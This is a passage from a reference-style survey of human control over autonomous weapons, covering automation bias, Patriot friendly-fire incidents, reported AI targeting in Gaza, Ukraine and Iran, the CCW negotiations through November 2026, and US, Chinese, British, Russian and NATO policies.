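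Duration matters because a commander's knowledge goes out of date. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues, using the example of projectiles, that control is weaker the longer the interval between a decision and its effect, and the more that could change in that interval. The environment affects how quickly this happens. Ireland told the Geneva group that a system on the open sea, with few civilians nearby, might need less direct control than one in a city.

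Limiting a weapon to a smaller search area reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks. Suppose a drone searches 4 square kilometres for rocket launchers, and 50 civilian vehicles are spread evenly over that area. The software wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles to its target profile, and the drone attacks every match. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the commander reduces the area to 1 square kilometre, it contains 12.5 civilian vehicles on average, and the expected number falls to about 0.13. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack falls from roughly 40% to 12%.

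A longer search adds to the risk in the same way. If another 25 civilian vehicles drive into the larger area during the search, the expected number rises to 0.75.

However, errors are often not independent. Suppose the software mistakes a common type of water tanker for a launcher, and 20 of the 50 vehicles are such tankers. The drone could then attack all 20, whatever error rate the manufacturer measured on a test range. A limit of one engagement would save 19 of them. Such limits are therefore valuable when nobody knows the real error rate, which is likely in a new theatre of war.

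### How control becomes nominal

A rule that a person must approve each strike is a weak safeguard without a rule about staffing or review time, because the person may have no time to think. If software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and one person reviews them all in an eight-hour shift, each target gets about 29 seconds. Giving each target half an hour would take 63 reviewers working eight hours each.

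More time does not help if the reviewer just trusts the machine. Researchers have documented this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and medicine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

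Given this result, a short introductory course could make soldiers trust a system more without making them better at spotting its errors. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey. Trained crews might do better, or they might do worse when they believe a missile is coming towards them.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet's identification signal was apparently not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British board of inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. It also judged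 that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired. Both aircraft were shot down even though people were in the loop in the Tornado case and on the loop in the F/A-18 case.

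A US Defense Science Board task force later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave the Patriots possibly millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths. The system was built for mass missile attacks, but only nine Iraqi missiles threatened the areas it protected, so it mostly observed friendly aircraft.

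### Evidence from recent wars

The most detailed account of nominal control concerns Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza to propose targets for people to attack. Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army accepted its output despite a known error rate of about 10%. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male.

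If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. The officers' accounts agree on the main points, but no outsider has been able to check them against the software or the strike records.

On many drones used in Ukraine, an operator picks a target through the camera, and software then steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the operator's link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These are wartime estimates, not trial results, but such a large gain would explain why both armies want the technology. The software usually completes a choice that a person made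 seconds earlier. In the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, however, it apparently selected the object to hit, so more of the decision was delegated to it.

The war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, brought AI-supported targeting to a much larger air campaign. US forces reported striking about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post, citing mostly unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's language model Claude, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, confirmed the use of AI tools and said that people always make the final decision to strike.

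These accounts are compatible, because a person can make the final decision about a target that software has suggested. To judge how good the decisions were, an outsider would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they rejected a suggestion. The rejection rate would be especially useful, because a very low one would mean either that the software was excellent or that the reviewers were not really checking its suggestions.

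News reports often conflate such systems with autonomous weapons. A Reuters story in ThePrint refers to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets. Public evidence is much stronger for software that suggests targets and for guidance over the last stretch to the target than for weapons that choose among targets unsupervised for long periods.

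### When there is no time for approval

Many officers object that approval for each attack is impossible in the situations where autonomy matters most. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 90 seconds after crossing its radar horizon 27 kilometres away, and a supersonic missile may leave the crew only 30 seconds. If several arrive together, nobody can assess each one. A drone that needs permission to attack also becomes useless when its link fails, which gives an enemy a strong reason to jam it.

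The usual reply is that people can exercise control through limits they set in advance. According to Varella, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany told the Geneva group that the law does not always require direct control during an attack. Germany expected people to exercise most of their control before the weapon selects a target. The ICRC agreed that people do not need constant physical control, as long as they control the weapon's effects. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes a formal method, the "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. A commander would deliberate before deployment and record what the system may do later, when events move too fast for a human decision.

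Human Rights Watch disputed this at the same meeting, arguing that a person must judge at the time of a specific attack whether the civilian harm is excessive, because the facts change quickly. Limits set in advance become less useful the earlier people set them, and the usefulness of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to use it. The group also rejected the idea that weak control is acceptable in remote places, since weapons spread and people misuse them.

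How well advance limits can replace human approval depends on the weapon. A ship's captain can switch on missile defence for ten minutes, against objects that fly low and very fast, with no airliner nearby. The captain knows almost everything relevant to the decision at that point, and it will still be true when the gun fires. A commander who sends a drone to look for trucks in a town for six hours knows much less about what it will find. Advance limits can replace approval for the missile defence, but for the drone they would have to be so tight that it lost much of its military value.

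Jamming also strengthens the case for limits, because it stops people from both supervising a weapon and aborting its attack. A drone that loses its link will follow the instructions it already has. The December 2025 draft therefore allowed for self-deactivation or self-destruction mechanisms, in addition to or instead of timely deactivation by people.

### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Control also matters because courts, armies and victims need someone to hold responsible. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the classic version of this argument in 2007. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmer may not have been able to foresee the act, the commander did not choose it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. If no one can fairly be blamed, there is a "responsibility gap", and Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is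 wrong.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a person can owe compensation based on fairly simple causal control, while criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Even if a government names an officer as responsible for a weapon, a court may be unable to convict that officer for an attack they had no real means of preventing.

Critics reply that the gap is smaller than it looks. Military lawyers such as Charles Dunlap argue that existing law covers a commander who launches a weapon without properly understanding it. States also remain responsible for what their forces do, even when no individual is guilty. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller go further in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), arguing that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly between soldiers and civilians. They think some autonomous weapons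 could pass that test, since ordinary war also includes deadly accidents for which nobody is criminally to blame.

The critics are right that a state can answer for an attack even if no individual is guilty, and that a reckless launch is already punishable. Their argument is weaker when many people each contribute a little and none behaves recklessly. An analyst who approves a software suggestion in 20 seconds, under orders to keep pace, is easy to identify afterwards but had little chance to prevent the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs the blame for a system that others designed, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Naming a responsible individual therefore does not prove that person had control. Logs of what the operator saw, how long the decision took and which alternatives were available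 would be better evidence, and investigators would also need them to find the cause of the error.

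## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and have tried to settle what human control requires. In 2026 they agreed on a working description of such weapons and a list of elements for a possible instrument. They gave themselves until 2028 to draw up the instrument, but have not agreed that it will be legally binding.

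### How the convention makes rules

The CCW is a framework that bans no weapons itself; its rules are in five protocols on particular types, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and the rest are optional. A new protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have accepted it, and it binds only states that accept it. Members have sometimes acted early, as in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before armies had come to rely on them.

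The members hold a review conference every five years and meet annually in between. They decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out. A deal is therefore likely to have terms weak enough for every country to accept. This gives reluctant governments an unusual advantage, because they can block a protocol they would never have had to join.

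Under Article 8 of the convention, any member may propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, a conference must convene to consider it. A majority could therefore start negotiations without consensus, but the states taking part would still expect to adopt the protocol by consensus. Panama suggested exploring this route in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

### From informal talks to a draft

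In 2013 the members asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the 2016 review conference then set up the Group of Governmental Experts. At first the group's task was only to explore options and agree on recommendations. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. That year the members also added the legal framework to the group's task. According to SIPRI, the group had disagreed on this question from the start, with some states considering the existing rules clear enough and others wanting new ones.

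Most members wanted to open negotiations on binding rules at the next review conference, in December 2021. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. A US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct also won little support. The conference asked the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022) and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022.

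The November 2023 mandate was more specific. The group was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), without prejudging the nature of that instrument. An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so each side could accept the mandate without giving up its aim. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, describes it as the group's first three-year mandate. The group's report was due at the review conference at the end of 2026.

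Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair, worked from a "rolling text", a draft that he compiled from states' proposals in 2024 and revised after each round of comments. Its sections were called boxes. In September 2025, he rewrote the first box during the session, delegates discussed his version on Thursday, and on Friday they turned to wording from the Red Cross on the weapon's critical functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). This method kept diplomats discussing specific wording instead of repeating whether they wanted a treaty. But the GGE on LAWS worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was, so any state could veto any sentence until the final night.

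Support for negotiations on the basis of the text grew during the group's final year. Just over 40 states backed them when the March 2026 session opened. By the end of that week the number was over 70, after a group of African states had joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In September Human Rights Watch put it at 76, of which 70 were members of the convention. Those 70 are about 55% of the membership, which is not enough because the body works by consensus.

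### Prohibit some systems, regulate the rest

Most proposals for an instrument have two tiers. The first prohibits systems that no user could control well enough or use lawfully. The second permits all other autonomous weapons on conditions, such as limits on targets, area and time. Under the Red Cross's proposal, a drone that attacks any person it detects in a district would fall in the first tier, and a ship's gun that shoots down missiles in the second.

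States agree more readily on this structure than on what belongs in the first tier. If the tier covers only weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, it repeats an existing ban. A ban on all autonomous weapons aimed at people would be new law, because the present rules allow attacks on enemy soldiers and do not require a person to select each target. This difference helps to explain why France told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the group's report confirmed the two-tier approach and contained clear prohibitions, while Cuba regretted that the report did not reflect that approach.

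### The expert group's report of September 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. It followed drafts dated 7 July and 3 September. The chair "stopped the clock" on the evening of 4 September so that the group could formally finish on time, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

**Characterisation.** Paragraph 25 describes autonomous weapons by what a system can do, and includes the disputed phrase "operating together". The group called this a working characterisation, and Türkiye said a subparagraph leaves room for different understandings later. The United States, which objected to much else in the drafts, praised the description as flexible and clear. Colombia and Ireland attached importance to both the paragraph and the chair's recorded explanation. They have good reason to emphasise the explanation, because a later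 negotiator could argue that the group agreed only to the paragraph.

The July draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions. The ICRC considered one of them essential. It banned the use of any system whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. In September, Brazil and the ICRC both reported that this ban had been dropped. Human Rights Watch found that the final text still restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

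The deleted sentence would have had commanders check before launch whether they could foresee what the weapon would hit. A general duty to comply with the law does not specify this check. Brazil regretted the deletion because it believes existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If Brazil is right, removing the ban from a non-binding text changes no state's obligations. But the deletion shows that states which call existing law sufficient could not all agree that it prohibits these weapons.

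Under the final text, control and human judgement are necessary to uphold compliance with the law, and some measures give effect to them. The July draft had more operational detail, in four subparagraphs that the ICRC wanted to keep intact. Afterwards the ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the report recalled general principles instead of giving the specific guidance that developers and users need.

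Norway singled out the loss of the requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Under that requirement, if a drone searched a valley for rocket launchers and found none, someone would have had to approve before it moved on to the next valley or began to attack fuel trucks. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the remaining text does not require constant direct control and allows autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised.

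**Other duties.** The report also covers legal reviews of new weapons, measures to reduce bias in the software, and other steps to reduce risk at various stages of a system's life. According to in den Bosch, these steps are based on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Humans remain responsible. The group did not agree on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, which is a large gap for weapons whose software may change every few weeks.

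Human Rights Watch published a list of what the negotiators had cut. Statements by states support most of it.

| Cut, according to Human Rights Watch | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | The July draft contained all four, according to the ICRC. Norway and Cuba reported the loss of all four, and Brazil and Ireland of three |
| Ethical considerations | Ireland, Panama and Cuba also regretted this |
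| Design and development | None of these states listed it among its main regrets. The chair said that some measures still apply across a weapon's life cycle |
| All international law, narrowed to humanitarian law | In den Bosch and Brazil described the duty of control as serving "international law applicable in armed conflict", which may be wider |

The wording on predictability had been in dispute for months. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, reported before the March session that some participants were already complaining that the current text lacked it. The wording was in the July draft but not in the September report. Another provision, which restricted autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature, was in the December 2025 text but was gone by the July draft, before the last night of negotiations.

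Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria said only that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the United States, the group ran out of time on matters such as the review of modified systems. Both explanations may be true, but of different paragraphs. Lack of time better explains the missing rule on modifications, which is technically hard to write, than the removal of predictability, which had been in the draft that summer.

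Germany, which had also wanted more, called the text an excellent result given how far apart states had been. The text's main value may be that the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Türkiye all joined the consensus on a description of these weapons and on the need for human control. A stronger text from a smaller group of countries would not have had their agreement.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

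The expert group had recommended that the review conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus how to continue. The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about procedure. Jornal de Brasília's *Rússia atrapalha negociação na ONU para regular armas autônomas* (2026) reported that Russian objections prevented delegates from adopting even the agenda for that day's debates.

Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed that members start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". After talking through the night, the members agreed on the morning of 21 November to "elaborate" an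 instrument by 2028, in the wording of the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

The choice of verb matters less than one might think from the argument over it. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted one. But the word doesn't guarantee a treaty, since the experts' weak 2021 mandate also contained it. A mandate that leaves the legal form open can still lead to a treaty. In December 2002 the CCW's members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions left behind by wars, and in November 2003 they adopted it as a binding protocol. The experts' task has changed, from producing "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now an instrument.

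Under the new mandate, the expert group must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. Thöni expects the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The mandate leaves open whether the experts will restore the provisions they lost in September or lose more, and whether they will propose a treaty, a set of guidelines or a mixture. If one state still objects in 2028, the members could end up with another extension.

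Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that binding rules were still possible. She also regretted that arguments over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how members implement the existing protocols. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate negotiating mandate. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns on AI risks, objected that states had agreed only to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

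### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, and the votes show how much support each one has. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, which he summarised in a UN General Assembly document of July 2024. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to consultations in New York. India did not vote against it again. The third passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. This time the United States and Israel voted against, as did Russia.

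In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, in which all UN members discuss disarmament, approved another resolution with 163 states in favour. The ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument and urged the CCW's members to act on it.

These figures do not measure support for a particular treaty. The 163 states voted for a resolution that does not bind them, and some of them are not members of the CCW. The 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted had gone further by saying they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text. Press reports from November put the number of states that favoured new rules or a treaty at about 100. A government can vote for the resolution in New York and still prefer a political declaration when its diplomats draft the text in Geneva. Even so, the votes are strong evidence that support for new rules extends beyond a few activists.

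### What governments want, and why

News reports differ on who opposed a binding text in November. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also named Israel. The delegations' September statements are a better guide to their reasons, although they predate the final bargaining.

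Russia opposed new rules most plainly, telling the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any preventive restriction or prohibition beyond existing law. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm that war does to civilians. Earlier, Russia had objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" because it was subjective and had no general basis in international law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia still wanted the group to continue as a forum for discussion and called it counterproductive to move the subject elsewhere. The group suits Russia's opposition to new rules because it moves slowly and Russia can veto its decisions.

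Türkiye opposed a binding instrument just as firmly. Besides its concern about treaties it has not joined, it wanted to protect research and industry. It placed on record that the report does not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye is a large exporter of drones, so such an obligation could be costly for it.

The United States did not reject a binding instrument in its September statement. It argued that the experts first had to work out in more detail how existing rules apply and what measures would help states comply. It asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions each year and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions. This is a reasonable process for writing a difficult text, but it could also serve to postpone one. The American vote against the 2025 resolution and the reports from November suggest opposition to a binding instrument, but the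 September statement leaves more room for one than Russia's does.

In a shorter and more guarded statement, Israel stressed that the report does not prejudge the nature of any outcome and offered to continue discussions within the CCW. India said that states face different security realities, that the technology is still changing, and that rules should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses. India has nuclear-armed neighbours on two borders and would not want to give up a weapon that they kept.

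In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed China among the states calling for a ban, though only on use, which would still allow development and production. China has also defined the weapons narrowly. A Chinese position paper of 2018 gave five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to exceed what people expected of it. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it without giving up much. In September 2026 its diplomats asked only for a mandate that every member could accept.

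LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that the Guardian counted Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one, so the evidence on Ukraine's position is second-hand. Ukraine's support would be significant because its army relies heavily on drones with some autonomous functions, and a protocol might bind Ukraine while Russia stayed outside. That support probably depends on a text that permits such drones.

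European governments hold different positions. Austria and Ireland insisted that another round of discussion would be pointless and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Norway agreed but wanted room for guidelines and other practical measures in addition to binding rules, with technical experts meeting alongside the negotiators. France listed the questions it thinks experts still have to answer, including how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" without specifying its legal form, and the United Kingdom spoke of a way forward with broad support. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper with options ranging from a simple extension to a negotiation.

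The ICRC treated an extension of the group's mandate as absurd. Its delegate told the meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". The organisation wants to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and those with unpredictable effects. It is also concerned that police or security forces might adopt weapons aimed at people, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Stop Killer Robots wants similar bans. The coalition's August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026), argued that the group's task was ending and that the states' common ground should now lead to negotiations. The coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch warned that without a negotiating mandate the talks would stall while armies kept deploying the weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*,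 2026).

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's case starts from the undisputed point that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions cover every weapon, including those not yet invented. A rule about a particular technology may soon be out of date, and a badly drafted one could ban a system that would have spared civilians. States that break the general rules would probably break the specific ones too.

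Austria answered that each government will otherwise interpret the general rules for itself, producing a "myriad of national approaches". The September meeting provided some evidence for this, as two governments acknowledged that states do not yet all interpret the existing rules the same way. Türkiye read the duty to review new weapons as varying from state to state, and the United States asked for years of further work on how the law applies to these systems.

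States could agree on guidance instead of a treaty, as Portugal suggested in 2021 when it proposed a compendium of how the law applies. In March 2026, UNIDIR presented a field manual with realistic scenarios and legal questions for each. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to revise than a treaty, and it would help an army that wants to obey the law. It does little about an army that prefers a convenient reading of the law, because guidance isn't binding and no state can accuse another of breaching it.

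The choice depends partly on which problem a government wants to solve. Guidance could settle when an updated weapon needs another review, or how thoroughly an army should test its predictability, but it could not establish that machines may never select people as targets. An infantry soldier who is fighting is a lawful target today, whether a person or a sensor selects him, so governments that find selection by sensor unacceptable need a new rule. The dispute is as much about ethics as about law, which may be why the deletion of the reference to ethics annoyed so many delegations.

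### Staying in the convention or leaving it

Before the 2021 conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) called on states to either open negotiations on a protocol or negotiate outside the CCW. After the conference failed, it concluded that they should negotiate elsewhere, as states had done to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. A group of willing states could draft a treaty, or the General Assembly could start a process in which a majority decides. Either way, one government's objection could not force negotiators to drop a provision. By 2026 Human Rights Watch was again asking for a protocol to the CCW, presumably because the agreed elements had made one look attainable.

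Singapore made the most practical argument for keeping the talks in Geneva. It also hopes for binding rules, but it told the meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states best able to build and use these weapons. South Korea and India warned that separate processes could produce conflicting rules. South Africa opposes moving the talks even though it wants a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

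*Code and Conflict*, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, replies that legal rules would reduce risks and protect civilians better even if some states stayed out. That is likely for the states that join and the companies that sell to them. It is less likely in a crisis between the United States and China, where the rules that matter are those the two governments follow. Singapore's objection also applies in part to the CCW, because a major power could refuse to join a protocol there too, although that power would have helped write the text and might follow some of it anyway.

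A wider forum could also cover decision-support systems, which the Geneva group's characterisation leaves out. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with broader discussions of military AI, which take place partly in the General Assembly.

The new mandate makes it harder for governments that want a treaty to justify leaving the Geneva talks before 2028. Two years is a short time for diplomacy, but drone warfare changes quickly, and Russia and others can use the time to delay. If the group fails, any 20 states could still take the agreed elements, and the stronger drafts that preceded them, to another forum and start from an existing text.

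## National rules and voluntary declarations on military AI

While diplomats negotiate in Geneva, armed forces buy and use autonomous weapons under their own governments' rules. The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

### How the US directive treats a weapon

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches a valley for rocket launchers and attacks any it finds without human approval. Officials first check whether the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, covers the drone. The 2012 version excluded cyber weapons, unarmed craft, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. The 2023 version has a similar list of exclusions, which does not include the drone.

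Officials then decide whether the drone is autonomous. This one counts as autonomous because it chooses its own targets. If an operator picked out the launchers and the drone only flew to them, it would be semi-autonomous and could skip the review by senior officials, as long as it had no mode for choosing targets itself.

Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) lists these exemptions, which are mostly defensive:

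- weapons that, under an operator's supervision, intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases or on crewed vehicles and ships
- weapons that, under an operator's supervision, defend deployed drones and robotic vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

In each case the weapon may select only equipment as a target. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, like the one that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, would probably be exempt because it defends a base. A supervised gun that protects an American drone boat might be exempt too, although drone boats firing at each other in self-defence could start a flash war. Exempt weapons still need realistic testing and a legal review.

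The drone in the valley fits none of these exemptions, so senior officials must approve it twice.

| Stage | Who approves | What the developers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for appropriate human judgement. The drone keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator. It has safeguards against failure and tampering. A test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. |
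| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | The drone has performed reliably in realistic tests. Trained operators understand its controls and can switch it on and off. Procedures, training and a final legal review are complete. |

A working group from several Pentagon offices, created in 2023, handles the review, according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic criticises this exception. Such a need is most likely in a war, when the Army would have the least time to find the drone's faults by other means.

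### Human judgement without a human in the loop

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it requires one. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy.

The directive requires that the design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase the United States prefers to "meaningful human control". A commander could meet this requirement by choosing the valley, the type of target and the length of the search, then letting the drone attack by itself. The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 version, like its predecessor, does not explain "appropriate levels". The main addition was the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which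 include the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences.

Because the phrase is so vague, the Pentagon in effect sets the standard through individual approvals, which it does not publish. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects to the undefined phrase and to possible exports, because the United States would lose exclusive control over exported weapons. A foreign buyer might consider much less supervision appropriate.

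Pentagon officials have helped sustain the misunderstanding. In June 2026, one said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. That may accurately describe current practice, but the department could change that practice without violating the directive.

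### Changes to the US rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No new version has appeared publicly, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The memorandum gives few details about what should change. The update must serve the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster while requiring systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For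 Debate* described a fierce argument in Washington over whether existing safeguards were adequate.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is its official procedure for deciding what to fire at. The version approved in April 2026 has a new chapter on the future, according to the Bloomberg report. The chapter describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also contains a warning of serious moral and legal dilemmas and a call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but not the guidelines themselves.

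Demand for such weapons is also growing. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. Its job is to build autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. That should send more weapons through the review, and reviewers will face more pressure to work quickly.

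### China, Britain, Russia and NATO

China's armed forces have published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. The government's published position is mainly a definition of what everyone should ban. A Chinese paper for the Geneva group in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have the five characteristics that China had first listed in 2018:

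- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill indiscriminately, regardless of conditions or targets
- they can learn from their surroundings and exceed what people expected of them.

A weapon is apparently unacceptable only if it has all five, so an abort button could keep it out of the category. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. The drone in the valley would be acceptable while its data link worked. It is less clear how China would classify the drone once an enemy had jammed the link.

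An American officer can look up in the U.S. text who must approve the drone and what its developers must prove. Outsiders can't learn from China's definition how the People's Liberation Army approves its own weapons.

Britain's approach is closer to that of the United States. Its 2022 policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added a rulebook, JSP 936, under which each defence organisation names a senior officer responsible for AI. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee complained that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes it hard to know when the policy applies.

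Russia told the Geneva group that in 2022 its defence ministry had adopted a concept for weapons that use AI. Russia says control can take the form of reliability, limits on targets, time and area, and an operator's power to intervene. The list resembles Western ones, but Russia lets each state choose among these forms, so another government would find it hard to show that Russia had broken its own policy.

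In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles help allied forces buy compatible equipment, but NATO cannot punish a member that ignores them. The EU's AI Act does not make up for this, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

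### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

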